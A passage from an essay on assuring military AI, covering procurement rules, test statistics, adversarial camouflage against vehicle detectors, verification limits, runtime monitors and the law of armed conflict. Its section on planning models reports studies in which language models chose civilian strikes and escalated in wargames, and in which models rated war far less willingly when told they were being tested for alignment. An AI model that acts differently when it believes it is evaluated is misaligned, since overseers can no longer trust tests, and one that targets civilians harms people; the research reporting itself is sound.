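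If the program marked a bus as a missile launcher, investigators would want to know whether someone had tampered with the training data, attacked the code or supplied a faulty model. The guidance covers general cybersecurity well, but it does not clearly require a record linking each release to the exact data and model used to produce it. Without that record, investigators may be unable to find the cause, and the team may not know which earlier version is safe to restore.

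The data task has a similar gap. The guidance tells a programme to secure the legal rights to its training data, but doesn't tell it to set a standard for the labels or track versions. The army could own all the data and still be unable to retrain the model because nobody had documented what the labels meant.

Even the explicit rating for testing is generous, because the advice specific to AI is in supplementary documents from the Pentagon's digital and AI office. A team that read only the core instructions might plan the same tests it would use for ordinary software. Lugo and Davis conclude that the Pentagon has plenty of AI policy but has not built enough of it into the plans that every programme must write. They propose a separate route for AI within the pathway. Its required documents would include an annex on data and define what triggers retraining, a return to an earlier version or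 a new approval.

If the Pentagon added an ISO/IEC standard such as TS 8200 to its optional guidance, busy teams would probably overlook it as easily as they do the existing guidance. The standard would have more effect if a compulsory plan cited it.

Only one of the two researchers, the one with experience of defence procurement, did the ratings, so another reader might have been stricter or more lenient. The study also stops at the end of planning, so it doesn't cover later work, where a skilled team might cope well with vague guidance or a careless one might ignore clear guidance.

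Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow did a comparable exercise on JSP 936, the British directive, in *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (June 2026). From a structured reading of its requirements, they identified eight areas of difficulty. These include whether evidence and arguments are adequate, how people and AI work together, and ethics, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, a web page with part of the paper's abstract and a machine-written summary. The summary adds the management of evidence. Cockburn and Farrow conclude that the directive is a foundation for governance, but that the ministry needs better methods, more guidance and more capable organisations to carry it out. They analysed the directive's text rather than a project, so they identify difficulties that teams are likely to have, rather than ones observed in practice.

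The problem of adequate evidence is plausible because JSP 936 lets whoever owns the risk decide how much evidence is enough. Suppose two officers receive the same report, which shows that a supply truck's detector missed two of 3,000 people. One could approve the truck and the other could ask for more tests in smoke, and both would have followed the directive. Adler and Klaes encountered the same problem when they discussed civil assurance cases with people from the field. Ideally, every auditor would reach the same verdict on the same case, but that requires objective acceptance criteria, which are hard to devise.

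Evidence from the Ministry of Defence's first year with JSP 936 is more favourable, but it comes from the statements of the organisations involved. The ministry reports that its teams and industry welcomed the directive's flexibility, and that some organisations adapted the central assurance framework to their own work. It also reports gaps in skills, data management and governance. Some of the experts who support the responsible officers do so on top of their main jobs.

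According to CSIS, the ministry has not turned JSP 936's monitoring duties into contract terms. Its standard contract conditions on intellectual property date from a time of patents and technical drawings, and do not properly cover training data or model weights. If a model gets worse after delivery, the supplier may therefore not have to give the army the data needed to repair it.

The ministry does have a place, the AI Model Arena, to test models in realistic missions and under attack. According to CSIS, it is still a pilot, without permanent funding or a fixed way to feed its results into checks on systems in service. Time may also be short, because in April 2026 the ministry opened a three-month route for buying software and AI, whereas large contracts had previously taken an average of six and a half years to award.

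### What outside assessors found in two civil organisations

Kim and colleagues interviewed people who had worked on real systems, rather than relying only on documents. Their method provides questions for an outside assessor to ask everyone from senior leaders to the people a system affects. The assessor then grades the process and the results at each stage of the work, on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and recommends improvements.

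They tried the method on two systems. One labelled business documents at a large private company, which had already retired it. The other was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second, and also asked six specialists in AI assurance, auditing or governance for their views on the method.

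The interviews revealed problems that an accuracy test would have missed. Managers had pushed for the document tool partly to show that the company was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. A staff member described one project as "building something that no one was asking for". In the housing project, a user could not get concrete information on how the model affected the people it was meant to help. Three successive teams had worked on that model, so some of the knowledge behind early decisions had been lost.

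A military project could easily have the same problems. Officers rotate between posts, and a program that marks enemy tanks may outlast several of the teams responsible for it. An assessor who arrives just before approval may find that nobody remembers why the team left out certain training images. Kim and colleagues recommend starting early, when people still remember their reasons and changes are cheaper.

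The trial was a limited test of the method. The researchers used the first system to develop their grading scheme, so only the second came close to being an independent trial. More importantly, they collected no data, performance figures or documents from either system, so the half of the method that assesses results went largely untested. The lowest grade on their scale for the final report is for assessors who lack the access they need.

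Companies may not want to give that access. A lawyer at a large car company could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance. A defence ministry has an advantage over a civil assessor because it can make access a condition of a contract.

### Why clearer requirements may not mean safer systems

A study can find a missing instruction without accident data, but showing that the instruction prevents accidents requires a comparison. The long-term studies that Kim and colleagues call for would randomly assign some organisations to use the method and others to carry on as before.

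Serious accidents are so rare that it is hard to measure whether an assurance method prevents them. Suppose an army assigned half its supply trucks to a new method, and the method halved the number of people hit. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 46 accidents among the trucks without the method and 23 among those with it, and no army should wait for that many. Researchers could collect enough data on near misses sooner, but they would have to show that the method affects near misses and accidents in the same way.

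Until somebody runs such a comparison, the case for these requirements rests on plausible reasoning. A record of which model went into which release probably helps engineers repair faults, but nobody knows how many accidents it prevents.

### The lack of published safety cases

As of December 2026, no safety case for a fielded military AI system appears to be public. A completed safety case would be the most direct evidence of how a military team uses standards, because it would show which documents the team relied on and where those documents fell short.

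Safety cases for particular British defence systems probably exist, since ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) gives defence projects guidance on writing a safety case and a report that summarises it. Researchers outside these projects have to work with proposed structures instead. In *Operating itself safely*, Spayne, Lacey and colleagues (2025) start from the Royal Navy's approach, which combines a certificate that equipment is safe to operate with a declaration that trained people will operate it safely. For a handgun, the certificate covers the gun and the declaration covers the sailor holding it. A weapon that chooses its own targets takes over some of the sailor's job, so they propose merging the two ideas.

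Some of the secrecy is justified. If a safety case disclosed that a truck's detector often misses people in thick smoke, an enemy would know when to attack. A loitering munition's safety case might reveal which signals make the weapon call off a strike, and an enemy could then imitate them.

But secrecy can extend well beyond such details. A 2018 *Decision notice* from the ICO, Britain's information regulator, concerns a request for a defence nuclear safety regulator's annual report and an uncensored copy of a Defence Safety Authority report. The Ministry of Defence had tried to withhold both, citing the effective conduct of public affairs as well as defence and national security. Neither report was about AI, but both came from the ministry's own safety watchdogs, whose reports outsiders would most want to read.

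Requests for information can still reveal that a project exists. *MoD AI projects list shows UK is developing technology*, by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, draws on a list of AI projects that the ministry released after such a request. Outsiders can use a list to ask whether a project has a safety case, but not to judge whether the case is good. The ministry's public report on its responsible AI officers has the same limitation, because it assesses how mature organisations are rather than how particular systems perform.

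Outside researchers can therefore check the rules but not the results. They can see that JSP 936 requires tests at the edge of a system's operating conditions, but not how many such tests a drone failed or who accepted the failures. They also cannot count accidents across programmes, and suppliers cannot learn from mistakes in competitors' safety cases.

Commercial secrecy causes a similar problem in civil industry. Adler and Klaes discuss splitting an assurance case into modules and hiding the contents of some to protect a supplier's intellectual property. A supplier might disclose its detector's miss rate but withhold the test data, so a reader would have to trust the figure.

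Reviewers with security clearance can open those hidden modules, so a secret safety case can still get independent scrutiny. But the public has to rely on the reviewers' competence and independence. A ministry could make these easier to judge by publishing an outline of each case, with the main claims, the standards used, the kinds of evidence and the names of the reviewing bodies. It could keep the failure rates and the conditions that cause failures secret. Outsiders could then see whether anyone had tested the truck's detector in smoke, though not how well it worked.

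## Whether test evidence holds under the conditions of war

Armies collect most of their test evidence in peacetime, on test ranges, on domestic roads and in computer simulations. A long series of tests proves less than people tend to expect, even under those conditions and even when the system never fails.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a driverless supply truck meets n people in its path and stops for all of them, and each encounter is an independent trial. If the truck's true chance of failing to stop is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

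(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 encounters without a failure, the bound is therefore one failure in 1,000. The rule also applies to hours of driving. To support a claim of fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, the loosest rate that SIL 2 allows, the army needs about 3 million hours of driving without one. That is roughly 340 years for one truck driving day and night, or four months for a thousand trucks. If one failure occurs, the army needs about 4.7 million hours.

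As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains, the 95% means that if the true rate were worse than the bound, a clean record of this length would occur at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the truck has a 95% probability of being safe, because that probability also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe before the trials.

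Zhao and colleagues offer a cautious way to include those earlier beliefs. The engineers state only how confident they are that the system meets a design target, and the method assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose that before any road trials they are 90% confident that the truck has at most one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. About 830,000 failure-free hours would then give a 95% probability that the rate is below one per million hours. If they are only 50% confident, they need about 3.3 million hours, so a weak prior belief does not reduce the testing required. Zhao and colleagues suggest that strong confidence could come from a simple subsystem that brings the vehicle to a safe stop, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods.

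These figures hold only if the failure rate stays constant, one failure does not make another more likely, nobody changes the truck and, most importantly, its use resembles the test. Suppose the army drives 3 million hours without a failure, 1% of them in smoke. Those 30,000 hours support a bound of only one failure in 10,000 hours in smoke. If the same truck later spends half its time in smoke, the test record supports an overall bound of about one failure in 20,000 hours, 50 times weaker than the original claim, because so little of the test took place in smoke.

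### Why war strains the assumption

The European Defence Agency uses aviation as an example to compare civil and military operational design domains (ODDs). Regulations define a commercial aircraft's flight paths and how its crew reacts to particular situations. Weather, traffic and airport operations stay within known limits, and changes follow long planning and approval. The ODD can therefore stay fixed, so old test results remain relevant. A military ODD can change at short notice because an enemy hides, deceives and changes tactics, sometimes specifically to mislead the system.

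The agency concludes that military systems must be able to adapt their ODD. The aim is sensible, but gathering evidence that a system works in new conditions takes much longer than adding them to the list of permitted conditions.

An enemy can also make failures more frequent than they were in testing. In civil traffic, hazards arise largely by chance, so a long enough test includes them about as often as later use will. If a detector fails in one situation out of 10,000, a port truck may encounter that situation once in years. An enemy will look for it and, after finding it, can recreate it every day. The average failure rate from the trials then predicts very little.

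The scarcity and secrecy of military data make the problem worse. Suppose the army has 30 pictures of a new enemy vehicle and the detector recognises the vehicle in all of them. By the same formula, the army cannot rule out that the detector will miss nearly one in ten of these vehicles. The European Defence Agency's *Risk Assessment Guideline for AI-Based Systems Annex* (2025) adds that if a team collects its test data in the same way as its training data, it may overestimate how accurate the system will be in the field.

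Military AI also changes faster than engineers can test it in the conditions where it is used. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) describes armed forces that buy hardware over decades but need to update AI models within days or hours. The paper comes from fortiss, a German research institute that hopes to take part in this work, and argues that civilian engineering methods are a good starting point. It adds that researchers still have to validate those methods under adversarial and contested conditions, and places the full demonstration in 2029 and 2030.

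The supply truck's safety case assumed surveyed roads, tested weather, ordinary pedestrians and no interference. In war, nearly all of these assumptions can fail on the same day. Shelling breaks up the road surface, so the braking calculation is wrong. People lie in ditches or wear camouflage, and some of them want to stop the truck. Smoke can blind the camera and the laser scanner together, and an enemy can choose when to create it. In the earlier example, the detector missed once in 1,000 and the scanner failed independently once in 100, for a combined rate of one in 100,000. If an enemy ensures that whatever defeats the detector also defeats the scanner, the combined rate rises to one in 1,000, even if the detector gets no worse. The detector probably will get worse, which would raise the rate further.

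### Experiments on camouflage and deception

*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) measures how much worse a detector of military vehicles performs when the vehicles are camouflaged. Most of the researchers work at TNO, a Dutch research organisation with a defence division. They trained the detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of vehicle without camouflage, then tested it on seven of those types, using 190 ordinary pictures and 303 of camouflaged vehicles. Mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how well the detector identifies and locates vehicles, fell from 86.6 on the ordinary pictures to 56.8 on the camouflaged vehicles.

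They also tried to recover the lost performance without training the detector on any real pictures of camouflaged vehicles. In one version, they drew black bars across the training pictures. In another, they used a generative model to paint realistic camouflage onto the vehicles. In a third, they first showed the generative model a few real examples of each kind of camouflage. The table gives average scores over three training runs.

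| Training pictures | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures only | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| A quarter with black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| A quarter with generated camouflage | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| Half with camouflage from the model that had seen real examples | 85.6 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

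The best retraining recovered less than half of the score the detector had lost and did not help with multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised military type that the generative model reproduced poorly. The version of the detector that did best on multi-spectral camouflage did much worse on foliage than the version trained with ordinary generated camouflage. An army that retrains a detector for one kind of concealment therefore has to retest it on the others.

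Stein and colleagues used only one detector and a small set of pictures from the web, mostly close-ups taken at ground level. The vehicles were usually still easy to see, so the difficulty was telling similar types apart. The task may be harder with pictures taken by a drone from above and at a distance. The score also cannot be converted into the rate of missed vehicles that a safety case would need.

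Patterns designed to fool a detector can have a similar effect. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, a 2025 paper, compares several such patterns under five conditions of light and weather. With normal paint, the detector's average precision for the vehicle was about 90%. One earlier pattern lowered it only to 87%, while another lowered it to 64%. A tester who tried only the weaker pattern could conclude that deception hardly mattered. The detector, YOLOv3, is old, so the figures are a poor guide to how current detectors would perform.

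Such errors are not independent either. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes patterns made to suit a type of scene, which still fooled the detector when the patterned vehicles were edited into five other backgrounds of the same type. Edited pictures are easier to control than a real road, but if the same holds outdoors, a pattern that works once may work all along a route and against every truck that runs the same model. Applying the 3/n formula to a thousand such trucks would treat them as a thousand separate sources of evidence, although one weakness could defeat them all.

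The risk annex warns that no single defence protects against every kind of attack, and that some defences make the system perform worse in ordinary use. The European Defence Agency's main white paper accepts that people will always invent new ways to deceive AI, for example by painting tanks pink, but calls this "a very remote concern" while systems still lack basic abilities, such as driving across country without satellite navigation. It recommends developing those abilities first, through large-scale testing on shared open-source platforms.

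This order of work is reasonable for developers, because an enemy has no need to fool a truck that cannot yet cross a field by itself, but it is a poor guide for the officer who approves a finished truck. Soldiers already use nets and branches to hide from people, and the Dutch results suggest that this can degrade a detector even when nobody is trying to attack the AI. Enemies also gain more from studying a system's weaknesses once an army has fielded it in large numbers. In the white paper's own example, an enemy covers missile batteries with vegetation overnight, which creates a problem for the next morning's mission.

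### How large a network a proof can cover

Formal proofs seem to avoid the problem of sampling because they cover every input in a stated range. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls it invalid to infer that a model is robust from an attack's failure to find an error. The attack may have missed inputs that cause errors.

The size of the network limits what can be verified. Complete methods, which always reach an answer given enough time, can need time that grows exponentially with the number of units in the network. Faster methods calculate bounds on the network's output, but these loosen from layer to layer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Suppose inputs a and b each lie between −1 and 1, one unit calculates a + b, and the next calculates a − b. The sum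 of the two units is 2a, so it must lie between −2 and 2. A simple method that does not account for the shared inputs puts it between −4 and 4.

Researchers compare neural network verification tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the final evaluation of seven tools on 16 regular and nine extended sets of problems. A single problem might consist of one picture, one network, a limit on how much the picture may change and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers still call neural network verification an open problem "despite significant efforts". One team also used a method that copes better with larger networks but gives only a probabilistic guarantee, so its results again depend on how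 well the samples represent later use.

Estimates of the practical limit vary with whether they count neurons or parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that networks with more than a few million neurons remain a challenge. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) puts the limit at roughly 10 million parameters. Beyond that, tools run out of time or produce bounds too loose to use, which leaves modern image networks and all current language models effectively unverifiable. The same paper points out that a proof applies to the network as designed, so a malicious compiler could still introduce a fault when it converts the network for the computer it will run on.

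Better engineering is making it possible to prove properties of larger networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the work between two graphics processors. One method nearly halved the memory needed, but the calculated limits became much looser in deeper networks. Another saved up to 39% of peak memory on some networks without changing the limits, and they used it to complete a proof for a network that sorts small pictures into 100 categories. This is progress, but it is still far from proving that a truck will recognise a person under a camouflage net. Even if the network were small enough for such a proof, somebody would have to describe every possible net mathematically.

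For now, proofs are more useful for small networks with few inputs, such as one that sets a vehicle's speed from a handful of sensor readings.

### Language models that advise planners

Armed forces are already trying out language models as planning aids. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, an American project to draft operational plans and test them in automated wargames, with human oversight. Unlike the supply truck's detector, a planning model often has no right answer to be tested against, so researchers put models into invented crises and look for patterns in their choices.

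Drinkall ran 90 simulations in which three general-purpose models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, made decisions for nations over several turns. All three targeted civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90, so the choice of supplier made a large difference. The models also accepted more harm as a crisis went on, which single-question tests would have missed. An average score for simulated civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

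These models were not adapted for military use, and newer ones have since replaced them. They also made decisions themselves, whereas a planning aid gives suggestions to an officer. The numbers therefore do not predict how a current military product would behave. They are better evidence that a buyer should test the exact model it plans to use by running it through a whole simulated operation.

Making the test resemble real use is harder. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. He varied five facts between low and high, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, which gave 32 scenarios. Each model judged each scenario ten times. He then repeated the experiment with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values"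 added at the start, for a total of 12,800 judgments.

The sentence lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. One fell from 26.8 to almost zero. The chance of success had the largest influence on the ratings of 17 models without the sentence, but when it was included, civilian victims had the largest influence on 12. This was mainly because success and public support counted for less, and Chupilkin found no clear overall increase in the weight on civilian victims.

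An army that tells a model it is taking a safety test may therefore measure behaviour that the model will not show in an operations room. Chupilkin notes that his results do not show the models were deceiving anyone, and the sentence he used to tell them about the test was unusually blunt. A sensible tester would still hide some test cases among ordinary staff work and compare the answers.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reviews earlier work in which just rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changed the models' decisions. Some models also recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. If a model gives an acceptable answer to the same prompt 3,000 times, the 3/n rule supports a claim about that prompt, but not about the different prompt a staff officer will write.

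More capable models do not necessarily solve this problem. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a wargame in which five models chose among 27 actions, from negotiation to attack, during a simulated 14-day crisis. All five escalated at first, without a predictable pattern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports similar findings for 12 later models, whose better reasoning did not remove the risk. It adds that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make a decision that leads to catastrophic escalation. Tests can still show that a model is unfit for planning, but they cannot yet provide the numerical assurance that an engineer expects for a brake.

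### Narrower conditions, new tests and comparisons

Limiting where the system may operate can keep the existing evidence valid. The army could restrict the truck to surveyed roads well behind the front, in daylight, and use crewed vehicles elsewhere. Its peacetime results would then remain a fair guide, and the truck would still free some drivers for other work. But the restriction only helps while the fighting stays away from those roads. The front can move, and an enemy drone can reach a rear depot in minutes, so somebody needs the authority to withdraw the trucks when the conditions no longer hold. The purchase is also hard to justify if the restriction rules out most of the journeys the army needs.

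Retesting after each update addresses changes to the model, but it is not done at the scale of the original trials. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that even after 30 billion miles of testing, a change to the code means testing must start again, because nobody can know whether it introduced a new failure. Zhao and colleagues propose a less strict method that can use partial knowledge of how the old and new versions compare, so a team with good reasons to expect an improvement can still use its earlier record.

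An army would probably test an update in stages. It could run the new detector on 3,000 recorded encounters overnight. If the detector missed nothing, that would support a claim that it misses no more than one in 1,000 similar encounters. The army could then drive a few trucks with the new version before updating the rest. Neither step would support a claim about a million hours, and the recordings would help with a new kind of camouflage only if they already included examples of it. The army should also refresh the recordings, because developers who repeatedly see results from the same test will start to fit their models to it.

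Comparing the AI with the people or equipment it replaces can make the target more realistic. Suppose crewed supply trucks in a war zone have one serious accident every 10,000 hours. About 30,000 accident-free hours would support a claim that the driverless truck is no worse, and a hundred trucks could collect these in under two weeks. In civil traffic the comparison requires much more driving, because human drivers rarely have the worst kinds of accident. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) calculates that a driverless car would need about 844 million failure-free miles to demonstrate half the human rate with a safety factor of two.

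Comparing the wartime accident rates of self-driving and human-driven trucks is fair only if both face the same roads and enemy, and armies may not have reliable accident records from combat. Human drivers also make different mistakes, so if an enemy learns how to confuse one driver, the next may still get through, whereas the same trick may stop every truck that runs the same software. An average accident rate does not show this difference until an enemy exploits it. Comparison is still the best way to avoid rejecting a flawed machine in favour of something more dangerous.

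### Runtime assurance

If engineers cannot test every condition in advance, they can use runtime assurance, which means monitoring a system in use and stepping in when it leaves its permitted behaviour or conditions. The European Defence Agency expects AI and autonomy to shift the balance of assurance from development towards runtime, because developers can anticipate less.

Several parts of this also appear in TR 5469: a monitor that looks for unfamiliar inputs, fixed limits on what the AI may do and a simpler back-up controller. The agency's white paper also describes systems that adjust their own behaviour. For instance, the supply truck might leave more room on a slippery road. Conventional safety devices, such as a timer that cuts the power when the computer stops responding, would remain in place.

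This is the most promising of the replies because it does not require the army to predict everything the enemy might do. But a monitor has to detect that something is wrong. Even if it checks for inputs unlike those in training, as the agency's risk annex recommends, it may classify a deceptive pattern as ordinary. Checks on physical quantities, such as speed and distance, are harder to fool than a second neural network processing the same image, as long as the sensors still work.

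False alarms are another problem. Suppose the truck meets an unfamiliar scene once every 100 hours, and the monitor checks the images once a second. If one check in 10,000 raises a false alarm, there will be 36 false alarms for every real one, or about one every three hours. The army could make the monitor less sensitive, but it would then miss more real problems. Unnecessary stops are more dangerous near the front, where an enemy can see the stationary truck, than in a port, where they delay a container.

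Many of the tools also still need research. The agency's list includes monitoring a whole swarm of drones, deciding when an autonomous system may act without its operator, and keeping the monitor from using up the computing power the system needs for its main job. A safety case that relies on runtime assurance therefore needs evidence from tests of the monitor itself under the same difficult conditions.

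### Stopping safely or completing the mission

When the monitor detects a problem, the system needs a safe action to fall back on. Stopping is a better response in a port than in an ambush, and the right choice may depend on who is aboard.

Suppose the truck is carrying two soldiers along a road under fire, and stopping gives each of them a 5% chance of being killed. The expected loss from stopping is 0.1 deaths. If driving on would certainly kill a person in the road, and the army gave every life equal weight, the truck should stop whenever the chance that someone is there exceeds 10%. On a quiet road at home, where stopping carries perhaps a one in 10,000 chance of killing anyone, the truck should stop whenever the chance that someone is there exceeds about one in 10,000. The same detector would need two very different settings. Testing cannot settle whether it is legal or moral for an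 army to choose those settings by such a calculation.

Stopping is easier to justify when a truck has no one aboard. If it stops under fire, the army may lose the vehicle and its cargo, which is usually acceptable to avoid hitting someone. But if the truck is carrying blood to a field hospital, patients there can die because it stopped. An enemy who learns that the truck always stops for something unfamiliar can also use this to halt a convoy.

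| System | Possible fallback | How the fallback can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed supply truck | Stop, or move slowly to a place with cover | Supplies arrive late or not at all |
| Truck with soldiers aboard | Slow down, or hand control to a driver | The soldiers spend longer under fire |
| Loitering munition | Break off the attack and fly to a disposal area | The enemy radar continues to guide missiles |
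| Program that marks tanks on a map | Leave the vehicle unmarked and ask an analyst | An officer takes the gap to mean that no tank is there |

The last case is the easiest to overlook because nothing visibly stops. The program should show when its output is uncertain, and the army should test whether busy officers notice.

The European Defence Agency acknowledges the conflict in its discussion of overnight updates. It wants approval authorities to help formalise how to weigh the safety of a system and its users against the mission and war aims, but it does not propose a formula. At a minimum, the safety case could state which fallback applies in which conditions, who may override it and what risk that person is accepting. If commanders can switch the truck to a wartime setting that makes it less ready to stop, the army has to test that setting separately, because a clean record in the more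 cautious setting would be little help in predicting how often trucks would hit people in the wartime one.

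## What the law of armed conflict asks that safety standards do not

An army could test the truck's wartime setting thoroughly and still not know whether using it is lawful. That depends on IHL, the law of armed conflict, which lets soldiers harm some people on purpose and forbids some unintended harm. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. These rules apply to AI as they do to any other means of warfare.

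### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The rule of distinction allows attackers to target only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A missile battery's radar qualifies by its nature. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives a harder example, in which a civilian bus carries soldiers for a while but goes back to carrying civilians before the strike. A detector could correctly recognise the bus both times, but attacking it could be lawful only while it was carrying soldiers.

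People's status changes too. A soldier who surrenders, or who is too badly wounded to fight, becomes protected without changing uniform.

Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The comparison depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect at the time, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a violation. Enemy soldiers' deaths do not count as harm in the comparison. The treaty contains no formula for weighing civilian lives against a military gain such as destroying a radar.

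The rules on precautions require attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low. Attackers must also call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition at 7:30 a.m., and it circles for an hour before it finds a radar beside a school that was empty at launch but is now full. The commander should have checked the school's hours before launch, and may also need a way to stop the munition in flight.

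If a supply truck accidentally runs over a villager, that is not an attack, so the proportionality rule does not cover a wartime setting that makes the truck less likely to stop. But Additional Protocol I also requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, including supply runs. A commander would find it hard to justify using that setting on a quiet road with no enemy near.

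The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* places the duty to comply with the law on the humans who use a system, not on the system itself.

### What a weapon review covers

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A reviewer has to answer questions such as these:

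- Does a treaty ban this type of weapon, as treaties ban chemical weapons and blinding lasers?
- Does the weapon by its nature cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering?
- Can its users direct it at a specific military objective?
- Can they limit its effects as IHL requires?

Reviewers under Article 36 assess a weapon's expected use, not every possible misuse. A rifle passes review even though a soldier can shoot a civilian with it. The article does not prescribe a method or a minimum number of tests, and no international body checks the result.

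States that have not joined the protocol, including the United States and Turkey, have no duty under Article 36 itself. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) argues that the duty arguably reflects customary law, which would bind those states as well. Turkey took a different view at UN talks on autonomous weapons in September 2026, stating that each state reviews weapons according to its own obligations. The source for this statement is an automatic UN transcript, which is not an official record.

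In its submission, the ICRC says that users of autonomous weapons must be able to predict the weapons' effects with reasonable certainty. It therefore regards an AI weapon that its user cannot understand, predict or explain as indiscriminate by nature. Testing can help users predict what a weapon will do, but it does little to explain why. A commander might know from 3,000 trials that a munition ignores civilian radars without knowing why it does. The ICRC's wording leaves open whether that would be enough.

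### How a system can meet its limit in an unlawful attack

A hypothetical contract allows the loitering munition to strike the wrong object in at most 2% of attacks. In 600 realistic trials it makes five such errors, a rate of 0.8% with a 95% upper bound of about 1.7%, so it meets the limit. The table compares four attacks with this munition. To keep the arithmetic simple, the true error rate is set at 1% in every attack, and each wrong strike kills two civilians.

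| Target | Civilians killed if the munition hits the radar | Expected civilian deaths | Is the harm excessive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spare radar beside a full school | 30 | About 30 | Almost certainly |
| The same radar at night, with the school empty | 0 | 0.02 | No |
| A radar beside a farmhouse, guiding missiles in a major battle | 3 | About 3 | A commander could reasonably decide that it is not |
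| The same radar after another unit has destroyed the missile launchers | 3 | About 3 | Probably |

The error rate adds only 0.02 expected deaths to each row. Nearly all the civilians die when the munition correctly identifies its target, so a more accurate detector would not save them. The two farmhouse attacks have the same error rate and the same expected deaths, and differ only in what the attacker stands to gain, which the engineers who tested the detector could not have known.

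Averaging risk across attacks makes the mismatch worse. If an army carried out 999 attacks like the one at night and one on the radar beside the full school, the expected toll would be about 50 deaths, or 0.05 per attack. That is well within a risk limit of 0.1 deaths per attack. Under IHL, however, the other 999 attacks would not offset the strike beside the school, and the commander who ordered it could face prosecution.

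A system can also fail to meet the limit and still be lawful to use. A munition that picks the wrong object 10% of the time would not meet the contract. But if the navy uses it against warships in waters with no civilian vessels, its errors may only waste munitions on decoys. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent. It adds that those constraints have been loosening recently.

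Safety standards treat harm to people as a risk to reduce, and an engineer can set a limit on that risk years before anyone uses the product. A weapon is supposed to harm some people and spare others, and who belongs in which group can change within minutes. Engineers and lawyers could respond by redefining harm, not applying the standards to targeting, or distrusting certificates. Few people defend any of these responses without qualification, though several come close.

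### Counting only unintended harm

A safety standard might apply in full if "harm" meant only unintended harm. Destroying an enemy radar would then be the munition's intended function, and a bystander's death would be a hazard. The framework that Kapusta and colleagues proposed for the Pentagon is close to this, because its single top-level claim covers both doing the job and avoiding unacceptable risk. Assaad and Dorsey support part of this view. They call military weapon systems safety-critical and ask why developers do not apply established systems engineering to military AI as fully as they do to conventional weapons. They partly blame the technology industry's habit of releasing products quickly and fixing them later.

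The redefinition works for a warhead that explodes on the launcher or a munition that strays outside its area. It is harder to apply to the children beside the radar. If "unintended" means that nobody aimed at them, their deaths count as harm, but the tolerable number would have to vary with the military advantage of each attack. If it means that nobody expected their deaths, those 30 deaths are left out of the safety case, because the commander expected them.

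Safety engineers already weigh harm against cost. The British ALARP rule requires further safety measures until their cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. It is probably the closest match between safety practice and IHL, because it resembles the duty to take feasible precautions. But IHL's proportionality rule can forbid an attack even after the attacker has taken every feasible precaution. A commander also has to judge each attack, whereas a project team can settle an ALARP argument for a whole fleet.

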